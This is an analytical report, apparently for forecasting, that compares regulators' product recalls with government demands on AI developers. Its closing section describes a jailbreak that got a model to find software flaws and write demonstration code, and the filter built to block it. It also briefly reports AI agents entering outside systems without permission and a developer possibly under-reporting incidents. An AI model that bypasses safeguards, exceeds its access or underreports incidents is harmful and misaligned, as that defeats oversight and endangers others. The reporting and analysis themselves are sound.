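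Retailers ended most sales of Kilitch's drops before the manufacturer agreed to anything, roughly as doctors do with prescription drugs. A regulator that cannot order a recall may still get quick results if it can persuade the businesses between the manufacturer and the public to stop supplying the product.

### Medical devices, where the power exists but the FDA asked

The FDA linked the textured surface of Allergan's Biocell breast implants to a rare cancer of the immune system. In May 2019 the agency said the evidence did not justify banning textured implants. New reports then brought the worldwide count to 573 cases and 33 deaths, and the FDA attributed 481 of the cases to Allergan's implants. On 24 July it asked Allergan to recall Biocell products. The company agreed the same day and extended the recall worldwide.

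The FDA could have ordered Allergan to recall its textured implants under section 518(e). But Eisai, Pfizer and other drugmakers had agreed just as fast to requests that the FDA could have enforced only through its slow withdrawal procedure. Allergan also had less to lose than the headlines implied, since textured implants were a small share of US sales and it had already stopped selling them in Europe. The case shows that a large company will accept a well-documented request on the first day, but it gives no reason to think the power to order a recall was the cause.

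A regulator's order can be useful even after a company has agreed to a recall, as happened with Philips's breathing machines. In June 2021 Philips began recalling millions of machines, mostly for sleep apnoea, because foam inside them could break down and patients could inhale the particles. Many patients did not hear about the recall. On 10 March 2022, almost nine months later, the FDA ordered Philips to notify them properly. It used section 518(a), which lets it order a manufacturer to tell doctors and patients about a serious risk, a lesser step than ordering a recall.

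Food recalls can also remain incomplete after a company agrees to them. On 8 November 2025, during a botulism outbreak, ByHeart recalled two batches of infant formula, and three days later it recalled all its formula. Some shops kept selling it, and the FDA sent them warning letters in December (FoodNavigator-USA, *FDA targets recall breakdowns after ByHeart infant formula outbreak*, 2025). Companies that host copies of someone else's open-weight model could be just as slow to respond when the developer withdraws it.

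### How long food recalls take

The best evidence on delays comes from *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017), an audit by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, HHS. The audit covered 30 of the 1,557 food recalls mentioned above, chosen for signs of risk such as a slow start, serious harm or press coverage. Companies took a median of 29 days and an average of 57 to start a recall after the FDA learned that a product might be hazardous. Two companies started their recalls before the FDA knew of a problem, and the slowest took 303 days.

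In 2012, the FDA warned Nutrex Research that one of its supplements contained an ingredient the company had not notified the agency about. Nutrex disputed this and kept giving away free samples for more than eight months. nSpired Natural Foods recalled its nut butter 165 days after the FDA identified a possible problem, and at least 14 people fell ill with a matching or related strain of salmonella. Oasis Brands took 81 days to recall all its contaminated cheese. At least nine people became ill and an infant died. The owner had agreed to halt distribution but then shipped cheese he knew came from a batch that had tested positive. He later went to prison for 15 months.

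The FDA called the 30 cases extreme outliers. By its own figures, companies started recalls an average of less than four days after it found a problem, and less than three days in the most dangerous cases. The auditors doubted those figures because the FDA's tracking system had the wrong start date for 11 of the 30 recalls, by an average of 16 days, and did not record when the agency first learned of a hazard. The average delay for the 30 was 33 days in the system's data and 57 days by the auditors' count. But the FDA was right that a sample chosen partly because the recalls were slow can't show the typical delay. That delay is probably closer to the FDA's figure than to the auditors', though nobody knows it precisely.

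All these recalls happened after Congress had given the FDA the power to order food recalls, yet the agency did not send a formal notice to Nutrex, nSpired or Oasis. This was partly because of the FDA's procedures. Officials had no deadline for asking a company to act, and they did not give the company a timetable in any of the 30 cases. They also could not begin a mandatory recall until a committee of scientists had assessed the health hazard. In the 14 cases where no earlier assessment applied, the committee finished a median of 27 working days after the agency learned of a planned or ongoing recall. The rules allowed the committee two working days once it had its information.

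An earlier review by the same watchdog, *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Monitoring of Pet Food Recalls*, attributed some of the agency's weakness to its lack of legal authority. Congress then granted that authority, but the later audit found that delays persisted. The two reviews don't show whether the delays became shorter, because neither measured the time to recall before 2011.

These figures start when the FDA learns of a hazard, so a forecaster should not compare them with the drug and car cases, which are timed from a request. The 29-day median includes the time the FDA took to decide what to ask for. If a company received a request on day 25 and recalled on day 29, its time in the audit would be 29 days, although it responded to the request in four.

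### Two readings of the record

Companies may agree to voluntary recalls because they know the FDA can compel them, in which case the power works even though the agency almost never uses it. Or lawsuits and damage to their reputation may already give companies enough reason to act, in which case the power adds little. Both explanations predict many voluntary recalls and few orders, so the rarity of orders doesn't show which is right.

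Kasel is the best evidence for the first reading, because the same company faced the same regulator with and without a formal threat. It refused the wider recall in autumn 2012 and accepted it six days after the notice. The facts about its treats had hardly changed. An inspection on the day of the notice had found enough improvement that the FDA decided against a seizure or an injunction. An FDA spokesperson credited the threat of an order, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Flexes Muscles To Achieve Kasel Pet Treat Recall* (2013). The agency had an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it.

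USPlabs is a less clear example of the same pattern. It did not recall its products in the 26 days after the warning letter, but did so three days after the notice. But the notice also contained new evidence. The FDA had reviewed the medical records of 46 patients and found that 27 had taken OxyElite Pro before falling ill, one of whom had died. Any company that kept selling after reading that would fear lawsuits. The recall might have come as quickly if the FDA had not mentioned an order.

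The kratom outbreak supports the second reading. Three other companies had already recalled their kratom by the time the FDA ordered Triangle to, according to CIDRAP's *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall*, and none of them had needed a formal notice. All four sold the same kind of product during the same outbreak, under the same law. Triangle probably differed in how little it had to protect. It had registered as a business less than a year earlier, according to HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018). Liability and reputation influence companies that have assets and an established name. The power to order a recall exists mainly for companies that don't, but Triangle ignored the order too.

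The Nutrex, nSpired and Oasis cases are evidence against the simplest version of the first reading, that companies move faster merely because the power exists. All three companies were slow when the FDA had the power but said nothing about using it, whereas Kasel and USPlabs acted within days of a letter that cited it. Whether the FDA starts the formal procedure therefore seems to matter more than whether the law provides one. For an AI model, a forecaster should give limited weight to a statute that officials have only mentioned in speeches, and much more to a dated letter that starts the legal procedure.

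### What could mislead in this comparison

The FDA can send a food notice only when serious harm is reasonably probable, so the companies that received one also had the strongest other reasons to recall. The danger from Standard Homeopathic's products was less certain, which may explain the company's eleven-week delay better than the FDA's lack of power to order a recall.

Company size is hard to separate from the type of product. The drugmakers that agreed on the day of a public request were mostly large and had other products under FDA review. The companies that received food notices were smaller, and two of the three drug companies that ignored requests were foreign. The FDA would have had difficulty enforcing an order against Eskbiochem even if it had been able to issue one.

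The FDA also chooses which cases to press, which biases the comparison in both directions. It sends formal notices only when its evidence is strong, which makes them look more effective than they would be if it sent them routinely. But a company that agrees to a recall when an official mentions the power by telephone never receives a notice, so the easiest successes go unrecorded. The FDA's staff manual, *Investigations Operations Manual 2026* (2026), also ordinarily reserves formal recall requests for urgent situations in which the agency has no power to order a recall or that power doesn't suit the case. Requests to drug companies therefore include some of the worst drug hazards, whereas officials can handle a comparable food hazard with a notice.

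A better test would compare how quickly companies recalled food before and after 2011, with drug recalls over the same years as a control for general changes in speed. The FDA's tracking system could not support that comparison at the time of the audit because it did not include the date the agency learned of each hazard.

There are too few cases to measure the effect, so its size is a matter of judgment. Two of the three companies that received a food notice recalled within a week, and the FDA could order the third to stop selling after one day. Kilitch took three weeks to agree to a recall, and Standard Homeopathic took about eleven. A credible power to order recalls quickly probably speeds up a recall by a few weeks to a few months when a company is resisting and has something to lose in the country. It probably saves almost no time when a well-known company faces clear evidence of deaths,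 as Allergan did.

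## What AI developers have done when governments objected to a product

Governments have objected to AI products many times since 2023, but they have almost never asked a developer to withdraw a model. Most complaints came from privacy regulators and concerned the data behind a chatbot, the images it made or its false statements about real people. In six of the seven product disputes described here, the service changed within 15 days, usually because the developer closed it in one country or removed a feature. No developer retired the underlying model. Only the US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models went further.

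### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 to 2026

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children under 13 from using it.

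The order was an interim measure under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it would change, and threatened a fine. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so a ban on processing data effectively banned the service. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. It said it believed it was following privacy law, and it refunded Italians who had paid for ChatGPT that month.

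The two sides then negotiated, and by 12 April the Garante had published its conditions for lifting the ban: a clear notice about how ChatGPT used data, a proper legal basis for training, ways for people to object or to correct false statements about themselves, and an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 28 days after the block. OpenAI had added the notice, a form for Europeans to opt out of training and a button for users to confirm their age. It told the Garante that it could not yet correct errors inside the model, and offered to delete the information instead. The Garante accepted this and set a later deadline for a real age-verification system.

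The Garante kept investigating and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' data without an adequate legal basis and broke transparency rules, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue over the period. That would put the revenue below €1 million, which helps explain why OpenAI could afford to leave the country overnight.

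OpenAI contested the fine and won. The Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the judges decided the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and that they never examined the alleged violations. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023 but later opened one in Ireland, and under the GDPR the Irish regulator normally leads on companies based there.

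The ruling came 1,084 days after the Garante's first order. OpenAI had complied with that order in one day and made its legal arguments only against the fine. The same pattern is likely elsewhere. A developer that intends to fight a penalty for years may still obey an interim measure immediately, because a block costs little and can be reversed, while open defiance would invite a larger fine.

### X and the Irish regulator, 2024

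X, the social network, used its European users' public posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024 to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's lead data protection regulator in the EU, applied to the High Court that August under an Irish law that lets it ask a judge to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when people's rights need urgent protection. No lead regulator in Europe had done this before, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024).

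X had publicly called the requested order unwarranted. At the hearing on 8 August, however, it agreed to suspend its use of the posts, according to The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024). Ms Justice Reynolds remarked that X had not put its own safeguards in place until months after the processing began, and had not given them to all users at once. On 4 September X made its undertaking permanent and the regulator dropped the case. The undertaking required X to delete the posts it had gathered for training, according to The Journal (2024).

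Grok stayed on the market throughout. The judge understood that X was already using the posts to train an early version of Grok, but the undertaking covered only the data, not the model trained on it. It was a fairly mild restriction on X's future conduct. It also did not settle the wider question of X's use of European posts to train Grok, and the regulator began a formal inquiry into that in April 2025.

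The Irish regulator had got a similar result from Meta two months earlier without going to court. In June 2024 it asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta agreed but complained that the delay would hurt European innovation. It started the training about a year later, with clearer notices and a simpler objection form.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Berlin, 2025

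DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had the most downloaded free app in several countries in late January 2025. Three regulators challenged the company over the next five months, and it responded differently to each.

The Garante sent DeepSeek questions about its data practices on 28 January. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek's two companies told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called this answer completely unsatisfactory and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had left the Italian market quickly while rejecting the regulator's authority.

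In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated. The Personal Information Protection Commission sent it questions on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend new downloads from 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it. The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the US without consent. DeepSeek stopped the prompt transfers and rewrote its privacy policy. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days.

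Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, had the least success. On 6 May she asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The stores must assess such a notice promptly, but they may decide to keep the app. Neither company announced a removal.

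DeepSeek responded differently in different countries, so a forecaster can infer only so much from the developer's identity alone. It had no office in Italy or Germany, and it seems to have judged that it could ignore regulators there with few consequences. In South Korea it chose to stay in the market, and appointing a representative gave the commission someone to negotiate with. Kamp tried to reach DeepSeek through the app stores, much as the CPSC might reach a foreign manufacturer through online marketplaces. But she could only notify the stores, whereas the CPSC now has a court ruling that treats Amazon as a distributor.

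All three disputes concerned DeepSeek's own app and website. The company had published the weights of its R1 model, so an Italian business could still run R1 on its own servers, and other companies could still host it.

### Gemma and a senator's letter, 2025

In late October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma, a family of Google models. When asked whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, Gemma had produced a fabricated accusation, with links that did not support it. Blackburn called this defamation and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

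Within about two days of the senator's request, Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone can try its models. Google said that Gemma was meant for developers, not for people with factual questions, and that developers could still use it through a programming interface. The weights also remained available for download. A single senator has no legal power to order a withdrawal, but Google responded about as fast as OpenAI had to the Garante's order.

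Google gave up little by removing Gemma from AI Studio, where it was a minor product beside the much stronger Gemini models. The removal also stopped the public from generating more embarrassing answers there. Blackburn had asked for a shutdown, so Google complied only in part. She had a little leverage, since she could still embarrass the company in a hearing, but Google's response to her letter is weak evidence of how it would treat a demand to withdraw Gemini.

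### Grok's sexualised images, early 2026

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. It produced sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children, and posted them publicly. Governments responded within days, using different measures.

| Government | Step in January 2026 | Availability of Grok |
|---|---|---|
| India | Notice on 2 January giving X 72 hours to act | Stayed available |
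| Indonesia | Block on 10 January | Returned on 1 February, after 22 days |
| Malaysia | Block on 11 January | Returned on 23 January, after 12 days |
| United Kingdom | Formal investigation by the media regulator, Ofcom, from 12 January | Stayed available |
| California | Investigation by the attorney general from 14 January | Stayed available |
| Philippines | Block in mid-January | Returned within about a week |
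| European Union | Formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act from 26 January | Stayed available |

On 9 January, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The British government dismissed this as turning an unlawful feature into a premium service. On 14 January, X said it would stop all users from using Grok's account on X to edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. It also said it would block the creation of such images in countries where they were illegal.

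Countries that blocked Grok do not appear to have gotten more than those that investigated it. The first change came before any block, and the second was worldwide, so British and Californian users benefited from it as much as Malaysians. By the time of the second change, X faced blocks in Southeast Asia, an Ofcom investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and British ministers who said they would support a ban. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these mattered most.

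The blocking governments obtained specific commitments from X before they restored access, but they also gave up their leverage quickly. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks within two weeks because of X's new measures, though Indonesia called Grok's return conditional and said it could block it again. Investigations move more slowly and leave the product on sale, but the regulator can keep asking whether the fix works. That matters because Reuters reporters testing Grok in mid and late January could still get it to produce sexualised images of people, even after telling it that those people had not consented. NHTSA had the same trouble with Tesla's software updates.

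### The European Commission's questions, 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems without permission, mostly during tests. These incidents gave the European Commission its first reason to use its new powers under the AI Act against leading developers, and it has acted in small steps.

The European Commission sent formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said they covered the security of the most advanced models, outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. A company that ignores such a request receives a second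 one and can then face a fine.

Cornelißen reports that when the Commission's spokesman Regnier raised the possibility of recalls in September, he also said it was high time for the developers to "get their house in order". He set no deadline and named no model, and the remark started no procedure. In the food recalls, companies acted only after a dated letter, so his remark should change a forecast very little.

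A week later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one of the incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but leaves room to argue about which incidents are serious enough. OpenAI had reported what seems to have been the most serious case, so Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the duty narrowly. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report a third incident, but Cornelißen says the Commission had confirmed to Reuters that it did. If the Commission concludes that OpenAI should have reported more, the company will be in a similar position to Peloton, which paid a penalty mostly for late reporting.

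OpenAI and Anthropic then received formal requests for information too. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, which enforces the Act on general-purpose models within the Commission, found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen named the two companies in an interview that Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

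Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. Both developers could argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and lawyers have questioned whether it covers accidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks. ARC and Takata also denied that their regulator had authority over them, and that argument helped ARC resist its regulator for years.

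So far, the developers have cooperated with the European Commission's questions, and nobody in Brussels has asked them to withdraw anything. More than three months after its first requests, the Commission was still gathering facts. An open letter from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to back the Commission in every step up to removal from the market.

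### The NSA and cryptography research, late 2026

According to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, asked the two companies in autumn 2026 to pause their research on cryptography. It also wanted them to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The agency feared that AI was getting close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet. The request was informal and concerned research inside the companies, so it is not direct evidence about a deployed model. It is still the clearest recent example of a security agency making a request of leading American developers without a public legal order.

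*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley (2026)) cites a Reuters account that Anthropic paused in October, and Google and OpenAI in November. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei (2026)) reports that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to their findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography (Anthropic (2026)). They also agreed that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

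If the Reuters account is right, the companies privately complied for weeks while disagreeing with the principle, much as Eisai did over Belviq. The safeguards also affect deployed products because they limit what paying customers can do with a model. But the request may not stay informal. Wheatley reports that the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for such research and to demand a first look at new code-breaking discoveries, though specialists doubt the plan is workable.

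More important for the forecast, VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased ones without public notice. He names no models and gives no dates, so these can't be counted as documented cases. If he is right, developers have accepted more government demands than the public disputes show, and those disputes over-represent demands that somebody resisted or leaked.

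### The cases compared

The clock in this table starts with the regulator's first dated step, which in several cases was a question and not yet a demand.

| Case | Clock starts | Power behind it | First response | Days to action | Conditions of return or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Order, 30 March 2023 | Interim measure | Comply | 1 | Back after 28 days with a notice, an opt-out and an age check |
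| Grok training, Ireland | Court hearing, 8 August 2024 | Court order in reserve | Comply | 0 | Permanent limit on the data; Grok stayed available |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Questions, 28 January 2025 | Interim measure two days later | Refuse, denying that EU law applied | 1 | No agreed return announced |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Questions, 31 January 2025 | Backstop power | Comply | 15 | Downloads back after 72 days with changes to data handling |
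| DeepSeek, Berlin | Request, 6 May 2025 | Backstop power, hard to enforce abroad | Refuse | No removal announced | Notice to Apple and Google |
| Gemma, United States | Senator's letter, late October 2025 | None | Partial measure | About 2 | Gone from AI Studio; still available to developers |
| Grok images, several countries | India's notice, 2 January 2026 | National blocks and threatened fines | Partial measure | 7 to the first limit, 12 to the second | Blocks lifted after 6 to 22 days, following commitments |
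| OpenAI and Anthropic, EU | Information requests, by October 2026 | Backstop power | Answer the questions | Not applicable | No request to withdraw a model by early December |
| Cryptography research, United States | NSA request, autumn 2026 | None made public | Reported pause | Unknown | Concerns research, not a product |

Developers most often limited where a product was available or what it could do. OpenAI blocked one country, DeepSeek closed its Korean downloads, X restricted an image tool, and Google removed one model from one website. Each change was small relative to the developer's worldwide business and could be undone in minutes. The AI cases therefore support the high starting probability of a partial measure for hosted models.

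Five services that became unavailable returned quickly, after roughly 6, 12, 22, 28 and 72 days, a median of 22. The regulators' conditions were mostly things a developer could deliver in that time, such as notices, opt-outs, filters and written promises. Only the South Korean commission published its investigation findings before letting the service return, and that case took the longest.

Legal power explains less of the variation than it did for food recalls. Google acted within days for a senator who could compel nothing, while DeepSeek ignored a German official who could in principle have ordered it to stop. The cases are better explained by how much the developer stood to lose by complying and whether it cared about staying in the country. This makes the record a shaky guide to how developers would respond to a harder demand. Italy was worth less than €1 million to OpenAI when the company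 left, and Gemma was a minor product for Google. A Commission request to withdraw a leading model would affect 27 countries at once and every business that had built software on the model. No developer in the table has yet faced a choice that expensive.

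## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, US officials asked Anthropic to voluntarily withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic did not, and later that day the Commerce Department barred it from giving foreign nationals access to them. By about 10 pm Anthropic had cut off every customer. The order was the most drastic step any government is known to have taken against a deployed AI model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter. The case allows an unusually direct comparison of how a company responds to a request and to an order, because Anthropic received both within a few hours.

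### The launch and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos models to find and fix security flaws in software.

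The US government knew the launch was coming. American and British officials had tested the safeguards beforehand, and a source close to Anthropic said nobody in the administration objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were strained before the order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier dispute over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when officials asked. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened export controls to get that result, while a source close to Anthropic says no threat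 was needed.

After the launch, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the finding came up during a call about something else, but a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked for feedback. At least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning.

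The White House asked the NSA to review the finding. The agency said it thought someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about the first half of the day, so the table notes whose account supports each entry. Times are US Eastern.

| Time | What happened | Whose account |
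|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet about Fable 5 | Officials |
| "Early Friday" | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | Officials |
| About noon | Officials first ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Person close to Anthropic |
| 1 pm | Anthropic gets a call giving it 90 minutes to take both models down | Anthropic source |
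| Before the letter | Amodei takes part in three calls with senior officials and makes no promise to withdraw | Officials |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| By about 10 pm | Users lose access | Press reports |

Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives the most detailed version of the officials' account. Cairncross and Bessent urged Anthropic to take the model down and work with the government on the flaw. Amodei defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official called the order a last resort after "begging them for hours". *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix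 the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused.

People close to Anthropic deny that the company ever had that choice. One told Politico that there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. Another told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses.

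Nearly everyone quoted on either side is anonymous and has an interest in the story, but their accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30, and the letter arrived at 5:21. Officials may well have opened with an ultimatum and then kept arguing for almost three hours after it expired. Nobody disputes that Amodei called the flaw narrow or that the models stayed online until the letter came.

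The remaining disagreement is whether Anthropic could have avoided the order by promising a fix. It almost certainly could not have delivered one that afternoon, since the filter that eventually satisfied the government was not ready until late June. In practice, the offer to "fix or withdraw" meant suspending the model first and fixing it later. One of Politico's sources says a pause would have prevented the order.

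Anthropic may not have known what worried officials most. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion drove the decision, Anthropic could not have resolved it by arguing that the jailbreak was minor.

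The day has to be scored as two events, the request and the order. Judged by its conduct, Anthropic first refused the request, although a more generous scorer could call it a delay because Amodei asked for more time. Anthropic then complied with the order in under five hours. A single entry of "complied, zero days" would hide that the request alone had failed.

### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

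Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Bloomberg saw the letter and reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)).

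US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The licence requirement therefore covered a Canadian working in Texas as well as a customer in Paris. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. When Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI could respond by blocking users located there. But a user's location does not show their citizenship, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

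Anthropic might have kept serving a few American organisations that it knew well. But those organisations also employ foreigners, and giving them access by mistake could have been a crime. Two weeks later Lutnick removed that risk by exempting named organisations together with their foreign staff. A narrower shutdown was therefore possible, but probably only with the government's help. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. It did make the order's effects visible to every customer.

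Lutnick may have deliberately used a restriction to get the models withdrawn. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

### Nineteen days of talks

Anthropic was negotiating again within a day. Lutnick and Cairncross spoke on Saturday with Tom Brown, a co-founder and chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, head of public policy, according to Quartz (2026). The talks continued until the end of the month.

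| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June | First calls after the shutdown; Sacks publishes the administration's version |
| 14 June | Senior technical staff from Anthropic are in Washington; security experts publish an open letter |
| 15 June | First meetings in person |
| 16 June | Talks end with the controls still in place |
| 18 June | Members of Congress write to Lutnick about the order; Politico reports that a deal is taking shape |
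| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for named organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available again |

The US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers arrived hoping to show they had already dealt with the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, said the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more. Agency heads then approved the result one by one. This is the government's description of the talks, but it is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which the company trained an improved filter while working closely with officials.

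Brown's technical knowledge helped because he could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes people who say that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Axios quotes a source who denies that anyone replaced Amodei. Lutnick's letters easing the order were addressed to Brown. A change of negotiator can be an early sign that a company has moved from arguing to settling.

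The first clearance, on 26 June, covered only Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at more than 100. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, but the government could name each of its users and had no such control over the public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

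Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, and customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access soon afterwards. The 19-day outage on Anthropic's services was close to the median of 22 days for the five chatbot services that went offline and returned in earlier disputes.

### What changed before the models came back

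The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse at ordinary work.

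Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public learned of this finding from Anthropic, which had good reason to present it favourably, but CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the order, so it had little reason to be lenient.

Anthropic also ran Amazon's test on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Judging by those results, attackers could get everything the shutdown denied them from other models. But the results covered only what the reported prompts had produced. The NSA worried about what else someone might extract from a Mythos-class model by getting past its filters. An administration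 official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached that level, but this did not address Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the reported output.

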